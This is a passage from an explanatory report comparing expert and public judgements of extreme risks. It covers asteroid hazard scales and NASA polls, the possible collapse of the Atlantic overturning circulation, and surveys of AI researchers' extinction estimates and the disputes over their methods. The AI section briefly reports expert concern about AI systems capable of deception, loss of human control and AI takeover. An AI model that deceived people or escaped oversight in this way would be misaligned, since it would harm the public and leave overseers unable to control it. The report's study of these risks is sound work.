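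Astronomers use the *Torino scale* to explain such findings to the public. It combines the probability of an impact with its energy in a single number from 0, for no real hazard, to 10, for a certain collision that would cause a global catastrophe. The asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3, which means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. Only Apophis, which reached level 4 in 2004, has scored higher.

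Specialists also use the *Palermo scale*, which compares an asteroid with the ordinary background risk:

*rating = log₁₀ [impact probability ÷ (yearly frequency of impacts at least as energetic × years until the date)]*

A rating of 0 means that the possible impact is as likely as a random impact of at least the same energy between now and that date. In November 2026 a newly found asteroid, 2026 WM3, reached −3.5 for a possible impact in 2045, which means that impact was about 3,000 times less likely than such a random impact. ESA called this rating "moderately high". At the time, the agency listed 2,221 of the more than 43,000 known near-Earth asteroids as having some chance of hitting Earth.

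After astronomers ruled out an impact on Earth, they still thought that the asteroid 2024 YR4, which is about 61 metres wide, might hit the Moon. The highest estimate of that probability was 4.3% (Parolari, 2026, *Un asteroide de 60 metros volverá a acercarse en 2032*). Observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 then ruled out an impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years (Farnocchia, 2026, *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*).

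The episode was close to a natural experiment on public worry, because the danger stayed the same while the official probability tripled and then disappeared. ESA's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) says that the asteroid came to prominence in early 2025, but people may follow a story out of curiosity rather than fear. To tell curiosity from fear, a pollster would need answers to the same question from before, during and after the peak. If worry hardly changed as the probability rose from 1% to 3%, that would suggest probability neglect. A fall in trust in astronomers after the all-clear would support Caviola and colleagues' finding that people blame those who warn of disasters that do not happen.

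Even a clear result would be weak evidence of how people judge extinction risks, because a 61-metre asteroid could destroy a city, which people can picture more easily than the end of humanity. A slightly smaller asteroid exploded over Siberia in 1908 and caused damage up to 22 miles away.

### What Americans want from NASA

Polls about NASA seem to show strong public interest in asteroids. In a survey of 10,329 American adults, Pew Research Center (2023) asked how important various tasks should be for the agency. The percentages who chose "top priority", together with those from an earlier survey, were:

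| Task | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring asteroids and other objects that could hit the Earth | 62 | 60 |
| Monitoring key parts of the Earth's climate system | 63 | 50 |
| Sending astronauts to explore the Moon | 13 | 12 |

Monitoring asteroids ranked first in 2023 only because support for monitoring the climate had fallen by 13 points since 2018. Support for monitoring asteroids had also fallen slightly, although *Pew Poll* (2023), a SpacePolicyOnline article, suggested that DART's success might be part of the reason for the top ranking.

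An Associated Press-NORC poll found similar support, with two-thirds of respondents calling it very or extremely important to monitor asteroids, comets and other events in space that could affect the Earth, according to VOA News' *Americans to NASA*.

The wording of such questions makes a large difference. In Ipsos' *Americans express pride in U.S. space program* (2026), 69% said it was important for the United States to land astronauts on the Moon, whereas only 12% of Pew's respondents had called sending them there a top priority. Opinion may have shifted in the three years between the surveys, but much of the gap probably arises because Ipsos asked whether a landing was important and Pew asked whether it should be a top priority. Asteroid monitoring rated highly even on Pew's stricter question.

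Pew's results seem to conflict with Friedman's survey, in which asteroid collisions ranked 97th out of 100 as a priority for government. This is probably because Pew asked people to compare asteroid monitoring with other NASA activities, such as sending people to the Moon, while Friedman asked for comparisons with smoking, terrorism and other threats to life. A person can think that watching for asteroids is one of the most useful things a space agency does and still consider almost every other danger more urgent.

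In a 2023 YouGov poll on possible causes of human extinction, asteroids ranked above AI, which came seventh of nine. About 44% of respondents thought AI was somewhat or very likely to cause human extinction, compared with 70% for nuclear war. YouGov set no time limit. Over hundreds of millions of years a very large impact is close to certain, so someone could call extinction by asteroid likely without expecting it in the next thousand years. The poll therefore doesn't show that people overestimate the risk from asteroids or worry about it.

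People can support monitoring a danger without trusting those who measure it, so these answers don't show whether people believe astronomers more readily than climate scientists. Knowing that would help to test Colo and Pommey's theory of why warnings fail.

### Support without pressure

Spending on asteroid defence is small compared with this support. In 2023 NASA's planetary defence office received $138 million of the agency's $25.4 billion, about 0.5%, or roughly 40 cents per American. DART cost $324.5 million in total. Human spaceflight receives most US civilian space funding despite only moderate public support, and The Conversation attributes such funding priorities partly to national prestige, geopolitics and economic interests.

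A small budget may be adequate, since telescopes cost less than sending people to the Moon. Rees multiplied probability by consequences and concluded that reducing asteroid risk was worth a billion dollars a year. The amount worth spending depends heavily on how much of the search is complete. At $7 million per life, the value that Wiener says US health regulators were using in 2005, the expected loss from kilometre-sized asteroids would have been about $8.8 billion a year before astronomers had found any of them. With 50 left to find, it is about $480 million a year. No programme could remove all of the remaining risk, but the money also pays for finding smaller asteroids, which the calculation leaves out.

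Governments do act on the danger. Jones (2026), in *China announces plan to build early-warning system for dangerous asteroids*, reports that China's plans include spacecraft to look for asteroids approaching from the direction of the Sun, where ground-based telescopes can't see them. But governments may build such systems on specialists' advice or for prestige, so the plans are weak evidence of public demand. NASA's missed deadline is better evidence, and it suggests that demand is weak. If the 60% of Americans who called asteroid monitoring a top priority had pressed Congress for it, NASA would probably not have reached its legal deadline with more than half of the asteroids still undiscovered.

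"Uninterested" therefore describes how little people worry about asteroids and how little they demand, but not what they want NASA to do. Their low worry is also reasonable on present figures, since asteroids cause an expected 68 deaths a year worldwide, compared with 1.2 million from road traffic. Experts who are calm about the largest asteroids agree with the public, so Wiener's reversal is hard to find here today. It may have existed in the 1990s, when astronomers had not yet found most of these asteroids, but surveys from 2018 and later don't measure what the public thought then.

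## Abrupt climate change: expert warnings and public awareness

Abrupt climate change is a better test of Wiener's claim than the largest asteroids are, because many climate scientists are alarmed about it, while astronomers are fairly calm about those asteroids. This holds only if surveys separate abrupt climate change from global warming in general.

Most people already have an opinion about gradual warming. According to Climate Action's *Majority of Britons now say climate change among biggest problems country faces* (2024), 52% of Britons and 39% of Americans call climate change one of the most important problems facing their country. People tend to think of this warming as slow and controllable.

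A *tipping point* is a threshold beyond which a change reinforces itself and pushes part of the climate system into a different stable state. In *Missing the (tipping) point*, Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues (2024) give the example of an ice sheet that starts to melt faster at 1.5°C of warming and would not grow back if warming later fell slightly below that level. Not every such change is abrupt. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses "abrupt" for changes that take three decades or less, but an ice sheet can take thousands of years to melt after passing its tipping point.

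### How the Atlantic circulation could collapse

The best-studied case for comparing experts with the public is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm surface water north. Keating explains in *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards ‘collapse’?* that this water cools when it reaches the North Atlantic and, because it is also salty, becomes dense enough to sink. It then flows south thousands of metres below the surface. The AMOC carries about as much heat north as a million power stations produce.

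Global warming weakens the sinking because warmer water is less dense and rain and melting ice dilute the salt. As the current slows, it brings less salt north, so the northern water becomes fresher and sinks even less. Oceanographers call this the *salt-advection feedback*.

In 1961 the American oceanographer Henry Stommel used a simple model to show that such a system can have two stable states. A stripped-down version shows how. Let *q* be the strength of the current, which is 1 when no fresh water enters the north, and let *f* be the rate at which fresh water arrives. Dilution weakens the current by 1 − *q*, and the current carries the dilution away at a rate of *q* × (1 − *q*). The current is therefore steady only when

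*f = q × (1 − q)*.

The current runs at 0.8 of its full strength when *f* is 0.16, 0.6 when *f* is 0.24, and 0.5 when *f* is 0.25. Above 0.25 the equation has no solution, so a current that has gradually weakened to half its strength collapses when slightly more fresh water arrives. Lowering *f* back to 0.24 does not restart it, because by then the northern water is too fresh to sink. In this model, the current restarts only if the extra fresh water stops altogether. The real ocean also has winds and many separate currents, so half strength is not a reliable estimate of its actual threshold.

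A collapse would take decades or perhaps a century, not days as in the 2004 film *The Day After Tomorrow*. Studies that Keating reviews suggest that, with medium emissions, the loss of heat would outweigh global warming in north-west Europe. The coldest days could approach −20°C in London and −48°C in Oslo, and most crop farming in Britain could end. The tropical rain belt would move south, and monsoons could shift in regions where more than half of humanity lives. These studies describe weather and harvests rather than deaths. Whether a collapse could kill a large share of humanity would depend heavily on how well trade and governments coped with the lost food.

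### Looking for early warnings

Instruments have measured the AMOC continuously only since 2004. Its flow has averaged about 17 million cubic metres a second and has fallen by roughly 1 million per decade, but scientists will need to keep measuring until at least 2033 to separate human influence from natural variation.

Some researchers therefore look for indirect signs. A system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which statisticians call *critical slowing down*. Suppose half of any unusual warmth or cold in one year carries over to the next. If the system weakens until nine-tenths carries over, the same random disturbances produce swings about twice as wide, and each swing lasts longer. Researchers can look for both changes in old temperature records without knowing exactly how the ocean works.

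Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, applied this method to about 150 years of North Atlantic sea-surface temperatures. They estimated that the AMOC would collapse between 2037 and 2109, most likely around mid-century, if emissions continued on their current course. The method needs a long record and a slow approach to the threshold, conditions they described as only "marginally fulfilled".

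Critics doubt both the data and the method. Sea-surface temperature is an indirect measure of the current, and clouds, winds and air pollution affect it too. Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, notes that water sinks in more than one region and could stop sinking in one while continuing in another. In Lohmann's model, it is hard to tell from the statistical signs whether a partial or a full collapse is coming, or when. Niklas Boers, who had published evidence in 2021 that the AMOC was losing stability, told Keating that such signs cannot predict a date.

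van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2023), in *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course*, looked for a physics-based warning sign by simulating the first AMOC tipping event in a state-of-the-art climate model. They found that the amount of fresh water the current carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic reaches a minimum before the collapse, and that the real AMOC seems to be heading the same way. The usual statistical signs varied with the years analysed. Smolders (2024), in *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse*, used salinity data from the same region to estimate the chance of a collapse before 2050 at 59%, give or take 17 percentage points.

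### What the experts disagree about

These forecasts are much more alarming than the IPCC's 2021 assessment. The IPCC thought the AMOC would very likely weaken this century, by about 24% with low emissions and 39% with very high emissions. It had "medium confidence" that no abrupt collapse would happen before 2100. That phrase describes the quality and consistency of the evidence, so it doesn't translate into a probability.

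In October 2024, 44 experts objected to that reassurance in the *Open Letter by Climate Scientists to the Nordic Council of Ministers*. They argued that the IPCC had underestimated the risk and that the AMOC might pass its tipping point within the next few decades, though they called the probability "highly uncertain". They also said it is not reassuring to have medium confidence that a disaster will not happen.

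Later model studies support both sides. One in *Nature* in 2025 examined 34 climate models under various levels of greenhouse gases and fresh water, and found that the AMOC was unlikely to collapse this century because winds in the Southern Ocean kept it going. Bonan and colleagues, who used real-world measurements to narrow the range of model projections, expected the AMOC to weaken by 18% to 43% by 2100, even with very high emissions. In 2026, Portmann and colleagues also used measurements, but with a different statistical method, and projected a weakening of 51%, plus or minus 8 percentage points, with medium emissions.

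Several news outlets misunderstood that last figure. Channel 4 News reported a more than 50% chance that the current would slow catastrophically by 2100. But 51% is how much the current would weaken, not the probability that it will collapse, as David Armstrong McKay points out in *Is the AMOC closer to collapse than thought?* (climatetippingpoints.info, 2026). Half of the present flow would still be more than 8 million cubic metres a second, and modellers commonly count the AMOC as collapsed only below 6 million.

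Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers mean by "collapse". Some use the word for a current that has already become very weak, others for the moment when it starts an almost irreversible decline. René van Westen told Keating that a simulated current might still carry 12 million cubic metres a second in 2100 and yet be collapsing. So a collapse might be unlikely to finish this century but quite likely to begin. Drijfhout and colleagues ran several models beyond 2100 and found that many of them eventually shut down. The main estimates are:

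| Source | Event and time span | Emissions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2021 | Abrupt collapse before 2100 | All levels | Will not happen (medium confidence) |
| Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen | Date of collapse | Current course | 2037 to 2109 |
| Smolders | Collapse before 2050 | Not specified | 59% ± 17 points |
| *Nature*, 2025 | Flow below 6 million by 2100 | Various levels | Unlikely |
| *JGR Oceans*, 2025 | Start of collapse | Medium | As early as 2063 |
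| Drijfhout and colleagues, 2025 | Shutdown after 2100 | Low | 25% of model runs |
| Drijfhout and colleagues, 2025 | Shutdown after 2100 | Medium | 30% to 37% |
| Drijfhout and colleagues, 2025 | Shutdown after 2100 | Very high | 67% to 70% |

Two of the rows for Drijfhout and colleagues give ranges because published summaries of their study differ. The percentages are shares of simulations, and they would be real-world probabilities only if the models represented the ocean correctly. Most models leave out meltwater from Greenland, and some scientists think the models make the AMOC too stable.

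The best-known personal estimate comes from Stefan Rahmstorf, a German oceanographer who has warned about the AMOC for decades. According to *Atlantic current system AMOC now looks far more likely to collapse*, he said in April 2026 that he once thought the chance of a shutdown was "maybe 5%" and that it now looked like more than 50%. He gave no date or emissions scenario for the new figure. Armstrong McKay thinks it roughly fits the share of model runs in which the AMOC eventually shuts down if emissions are between medium and high.

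Not all experts share Rahmstorf's view. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of 61 experts from 11 countries who met in June 2026 to discuss the evidence. They broadly agreed that the AMOC will weaken and that statistical early warnings are "not yet fit for purpose", partly because of false alarms. They disagreed about whether it has weakened since 1850 and whether realistic warming could make it tip.

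Scientists have long thought that the AMOC shut down completely during some cold periods of the last ice age, but the workshop participants considered the evidence for this less robust than it once seemed. They also doubted that experiments which add large amounts of fresh water to a model reveal much about a collapse caused by warming. Many of the simulations in which the AMOC has tipped are experiments of this kind.

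An invited workshop is not a random sample, but it is better evidence of specialists' views than an open letter. Specialists widely expect the current to weaken, and many take a collapse seriously, but they do not agree that a collapse is likely.

### What the public knows

*Beyond the Tipping Point* (Bellamy and Hulme, 2011) was among the first studies to ask people about abrupt climate change separately from climate change in general. Its 287 respondents came from a single British university. Concern was highest among people with egalitarian values, and many respondents felt helpless.

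A much larger survey followed in Bellamy (2023), in *Public perceptions of climate tipping points*, with 1,773 people representative of the British public. Bellamy introduced the idea of tipping points and asked which of ten examples people had heard of before. The results included:

| Possible tipping point | Already aware (%) |
|---|---|
| Loss of Arctic sea ice | 58.3 |
| Dieback of the Amazon rainforest | 54.1 |
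| Loss of the Greenland ice sheet | 49.5 |
| Thawing of Siberian permafrost | 35.6 |
| Slowdown of the Atlantic circulation | 19.6 |
| None of the ten | 25.4 |

Bellamy then showed everyone a map of the ten, with their likely effects, and asked which were likely to happen and which seriously threatened humanity. The Atlantic slowdown ranked last as a threat and near last for likelihood, so describing its effects did not make it stand out.

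Measured awareness was even lower in Norway, where Nadeau and colleagues asked 851 adults about tipping points in late 2022 without giving a definition or examples. Only 13% could name a tipping point or describe one of its features correctly, and 29% had never heard the term. Most correct examples concerned melting ice. Ocean or air currents came up only seven times, even though an AMOC collapse would affect Norway severely. Recalling an example unaided is harder than recognising one on a list, so Norwegians do not necessarily know less than the British. After reading a short text on tipping points, only 27% agreed that it contained new information, which suggests that some people knew more than they could recall.

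Both surveys probably understate awareness today because they took place before the forecast by Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen and the open letter made headlines. Keating found that 14 news articles worldwide spelled out the AMOC's full name in 2006, compared with 1,033 in 2024.

International polls seem to show otherwise. Earth4All's *Global Commons Survey 2024 Global* (2024) reports that 69% of people in the G20, a group of major economies, agreed that human activity has brought the Earth close to tipping points. The figure was 73% in the 2021 survey, according to the Global Commons Alliance. The question explains the term, so someone who has never heard of tipping points can still agree.

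Earth4All's *Global Commons Survey 2024 USA Country Deck* (2024) gives the exact wording. Ipsos interviewed 22,000 adults in 22 countries online in March and April 2024 and asked whether they agreed that the Earth is close to points at which climate or nature, "such as rainforests or glaciers", may change suddenly or become harder to stabilise. A person who expects only gradual warming could agree with the second half of that statement. People also tend to agree with survey statements, and this one did not mention oceans or a date.

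The same survey found that 59% of people in the G20 were extremely or very worried about the state of nature. This stated concern is high but not specific to tipping points, since a respondent could be thinking of plastic waste or a polluted river.

### Whether an explanation changes people's minds

In experiments, explaining tipping points to people has had little or no effect on their concern. This suggests that never having heard of tipping points is not the only reason people are calm about them.

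In *Tipping points ahead?*, Formanski, Pein and colleagues (2022) recruited 398 people online in 2020 and randomly assigned them to four groups. The first group read that unchecked emissions would cause abrupt changes once the climate passed certain thresholds, and saw a graph of temperatures rising ever faster. The second read about continuous change and saw a straight-line graph. The third read only basic facts about climate change, and the fourth read nothing.

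The first group thought abrupt changes were more likely than the second group did. But they did not think the consequences would be more catastrophic or harder to control, or judge the overall risk to be higher. People who read about either kind of change were willing to donate more to environmental organisations than people who read nothing. Reading about climate change therefore seems to have increased support for action, whether or not the message mentioned tipping points.

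Nadeau and colleagues found a slightly larger effect in their Norwegian survey. Half of the participants read a two- to three-minute text about tipping points, and the rest read a similar one about climate change in general. Concern rose significantly only in the tipping-point group, but afterwards the two groups differed by just 0.08 standard deviations. The main change was that people who had already agreed they were concerned now "completely" agreed. Nadeau and colleagues suspect the text was too short to teach people much.

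More dramatic presentations have had mixed results. A survey of 404 people who saw *The Day After Tomorrow*, in which the AMOC shuts down, found that the film increased their concern about climate change but made abrupt changes seem less likely and further away. This fits Wiener's suspicion that disaster films make a danger look silly. In another study, climate conference attendees played a negotiation game about tipping points. Their ratings did not change significantly, though their comments suggested more concern. Many were already very worried, which left little room for an increase.

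These experiments provide little evidence about support for particular policies. Bellamy found majority support for all six responses he described, from 83% for energy efficiency to 56% for reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. But everyone in his survey had first read about tipping points, so he could not tell whether the information had affected their support. Only 20% expected humanity to respond effectively to tipping points, compared with 29% for climate change in general, and such pessimism may weaken demand for action.

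### Where experts and the public differ

When a pollster explains the idea of tipping points, most people accept that the Earth is close to them. This view appears at least as urgent as the open letter's. Neither the Global Commons surveys nor Bellamy's measured people's estimates of the probability of an AMOC collapse, so they can't show whether the public would give a lower estimate than the experts.

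The clearest difference is in knowledge of particular dangers. People have heard of melting ice and burning forests, which can be photographed, but few have heard of the AMOC, an ocean current that nobody can see. This supports Wiener's idea of unavailability, although a famous film about the AMOC evidently did not make it familiar for long.

Even so, the British public's low ranking of the AMOC was close to expert opinion at the time. The expert assessments Bellamy used for comparison rated its slowdown as low in probability and moderate in impact. Some specialists have since become much more worried, so any gap today may exist partly because the public has not yet heard about that change.

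If Rahmstorf is right, an AMOC shutdown is more likely than not. Like a large nuclear war, it is ultra-rare only in human experience. How people think about tiny probabilities would then explain little of why they neglect it. But Wiener's point about learning would still apply, because the AMOC could pass its tipping point decades before the worst cold arrived, and by then cutting emissions would no longer restore the current.

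## Artificial intelligence: what surveys of experts show

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 open letter, *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories chose to sign, so surveys are needed to show whether the whole field shares their concern or only part of it does.

Three research teams have recently published such surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports probabilities given by researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports what worried them most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how much harm specialists in AI risk expected by 2030. A fourth, much smaller survey covered people at a summit for leaders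 in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI from causing serious harm.

| Survey | Who answered | When | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals | October 2023 | 15% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers | June to July 2024 | 4% |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 specialists in AI risk | September to November 2025 | 20%, where known |
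| Summit survey | 59 leaders in AI safety | February 2026 | Not known |

### A median of 5%

Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 researchers and paid those who took part. They asked respondents to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100 percentage points among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% and the mean was 9%. About 38% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

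Respondents also received one of three more direct questions, which the researchers assigned at random. "Extinction" in this table includes "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| What is the probability that ... | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction? | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction? | 661 | 10% | 51% |
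| AI advances cause extinction within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median estimate for extinction through loss of control of AI was twice as high as the median for extinction from AI in general, even though the general category includes loss of control and so must be at least as likely. Perhaps naming a cause made extinction easier to imagine. Whatever the reason, the 5% figure is rough.

The 5% also covers outcomes in which people are "disempowered" but survive, so it is not the chance that everyone dies. Katja Grace, who led the survey, accepts this in an *FAQ* that her research organisation, AI Impacts, published to defend the method. She says it is unclear how much of the probability refers to literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low.

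About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. More than half attributed other people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, but 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. In 2022, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In 2023, they gave the same chance by 2047, yet their mean estimate for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 524 AI researchers in which the median for extremely bad outcomes was lower, at 2%. They also cite a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, 36% of whom thought it plausible that AI decisions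 could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but has apparently not published the results, and the 2023 answers are old for such a fast-moving field. In 2023, respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a collection of mathematics manuscripts by an OpenAI model, which the company had released by October 2026. Researchers who were so wrong about what AI could do may since have changed their minds about its dangers, in either direction.

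### Why so few name extinction as their greatest worry

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, deliberately avoided asking for probabilities. They found that 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. They also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Some of the results were:

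| Greatest worry | Share of answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6 |
| Misuse | 9.9 |
| Misinformation | 8.8 |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1 |
| Alignment and control | 4.0 |
| Existential risk | 3.4 |
| Disempowerment of humans | 1.0 |

No worry dominated, and even malicious use came up in only about a tenth of the answers, though much of the attention went to the 3.4% figure for existential risk. The categories also split up what Grace and colleagues put in a single question. An answer about losing control of AI could count under "alignment and control" rather than "existential risk". Each answer could belong to up to three categories, so the last three rows of the table together cover between 4.0% and 8.4% of answers, which is still a small minority.

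This result is consistent with a median of 5%, because a top worry and a probability are different measures, and neither figure can be worked out from the other. If every researcher thought that AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction and was certain to spread misinformation, all of them could name misinformation as their greatest worry, and the median for extinction would still be 5%. If instead 3% of researchers were sure that AI would kill everyone and the rest were sure it would not, 3% would name extinction and the median would be zero.

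Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much concern various AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. So researchers whose median estimate of the probability of extinction was 5% also worried about much the same everyday harms as O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents.

The two results are still hard to reconcile for someone who judges risks by expected loss. A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected 400 million deaths, far more than anyone expects from misinformation or unemployment. A researcher who reasoned this way and firmly believed the 5% figure would name extinction. Some respondents may have been thinking of disempowerment rather than death, or of a date too distant to worry about. Others may not have taken their own estimate very seriously. Experts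 may also be as prone to mass numbing as anyone else.

Whether AI researchers are warning about extinction depends on the measure used. Few rank it first among their worries, but their median estimate of its probability over the next 100 years is 5%, about 6,000 times the remaining chance that a kilometre-wide asteroid will hit the Earth in a century.

### A lower threshold for catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, report much higher probabilities over a much shorter period. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds and covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one.

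For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They first assumed that governments and companies would add no new safeguards. The average probability they gave to a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 21% for people using AI in weapons and cyberattacks. When the experts assumed practical, cost-effective safeguards, both averages fell to about 12%, and five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%.

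"Catastrophic" means something much milder here than in the 2022 forecasting tournament, where a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues used it for more than a million deaths (road traffic kills that many every year), more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to things such as democracy. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some AI risks already cause more damage than that in a year. An expert could therefore expect fraud to cause a catastrophe without thinking that humanity was in danger.

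Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasters using the stricter definition gave AI only a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The choice of experts also affects these estimates, but the Delphi estimates would be higher even if the same people had made both, because the Delphi threshold for deaths is 800 times lower and its other thresholds require no deaths.

Adding the 18 risks together would also be wrong. If each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% if the risks were independent, but could be close to 10% if they were different descriptions of the same few disasters. The team did not ask for a combined probability and thinks the outcomes are probably linked.

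The answer format may also have raised the numbers. An expert with no real opinion could split the 100 points equally, giving a catastrophe 20%, which is close to the highest averages in the study. Many of the averages were much lower, so not every expert can have done this, but even a few such answers would raise an average that should be small.

According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is a good reason for governments to act on these risks. The study is weak evidence about extinction, though, because most of the outcomes it would class as catastrophic are far too small to be ultra-rare extreme risks.

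The summit survey of February 2026 did ask about extinction. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 5% estimate for AI alone. Some respondents distinguished sharply between extinction and disempowerment, including one who put the first below 10% but saw a significant chance of the second.

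These people work on existential risk because they already consider it serious, so a high median is to be expected. More surprisingly, 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, but the group as a whole leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing AI itself from taking over.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey in which an audience at Harvard University was more pessimistic than the researchers. Before the event began, their median answer to a slightly altered version of Grace and colleagues' question was around 50%. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of existential risk from AI, and they answered more than two years after the researchers, following a great deal of progress in AI.

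### The dispute over methods

If worried respondents can raise a survey's median to 25% or 50%, they may also have raised the 5% median in the survey by Grace and colleagues. About 85% of the researchers contacted for that survey did not take part, and those who did may have been unusually worried. O'Donovan and colleagues add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, and that asking researchers for forecasts treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future. They also argue that a single probability hides how uncertain and divided researchers are.

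Grace replies that most people could not have known when they agreed to take part that the survey would ask about extinction. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress", extinction first came up on the third page of questions, and 95% of those who started answering reached the end. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who had barely considered the subject are unlikely to have taken part because they feared extinction.

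This largely answers the criticism that activists dominated the survey. But the 85% who didn't respond may differ from respondents in other ways, and so might have given different answers. Women, for example, responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. These known biases are small and partly cancel out.

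Grace also says that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size, and that O'Donovan and colleagues had a rate of only 4% and left out a fifth of the completed questionnaires. O'Donovan and colleagues give their rate as 7.6%, counting everyone who began the survey. They analysed only finished surveys from people who had ticked a consent box. Unlike Grace and colleagues, they did not pay participants, and they accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. Their low figure for existential risk is therefore at least as open to self-selection bias as the 5% reported by Grace and colleagues.

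*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the opposite possibility, that surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. This would not necessarily make the results less alarming, because researchers who expect little of AI have less reason to fear it. Among O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents, 5% of those who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

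Self-selection is a bigger problem for the Delphi study. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or through other participants' recommendations, and 163 of them took part. The other 109 participants came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. The team accepts that such volunteers may worry more than other experts, and that forecasters with a proven record might have given more accurate probabilities. It chose specialists because generalists would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart.

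The effect of question wording is harder to guard against. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better than people and others when they would be able to do every *occupation*. The answers should have been close, but the forecasts gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. If such a small change in wording can move a forecast by 69 years, a different question about extinction might have produced a very different probability.

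Grace doubts that researchers answer "5%" to express a tiny chance. She argues that someone who believes the probability is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. But the college graduates questioned alongside the tournament also gave 5%, for extinction from all causes, and their figure fell sharply when the question asked for odds and included examples. Grace's stronger argument is that AI researchers are used to numbers, and that those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities. The odds format has not been tried on AI researchers, so it is unknown how much less it would change their answers.

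Critics also look at who funded the research. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on existential risk, funded Grace and colleagues' survey. Grace says she has little reason to please anyone because such funding is easy to find, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the Delphi study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say it did not influence the results.

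Respondents can also have financial interests. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. If their employers' interests affected their answers, the effect was to make the risks seem smaller. In September 2026, by contrast, critics accused people at AI companies of exaggerating the risks.

### The warnings of September 2026

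On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He wrote on X that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were racing to build "self-improving superintelligence", and that people developing AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

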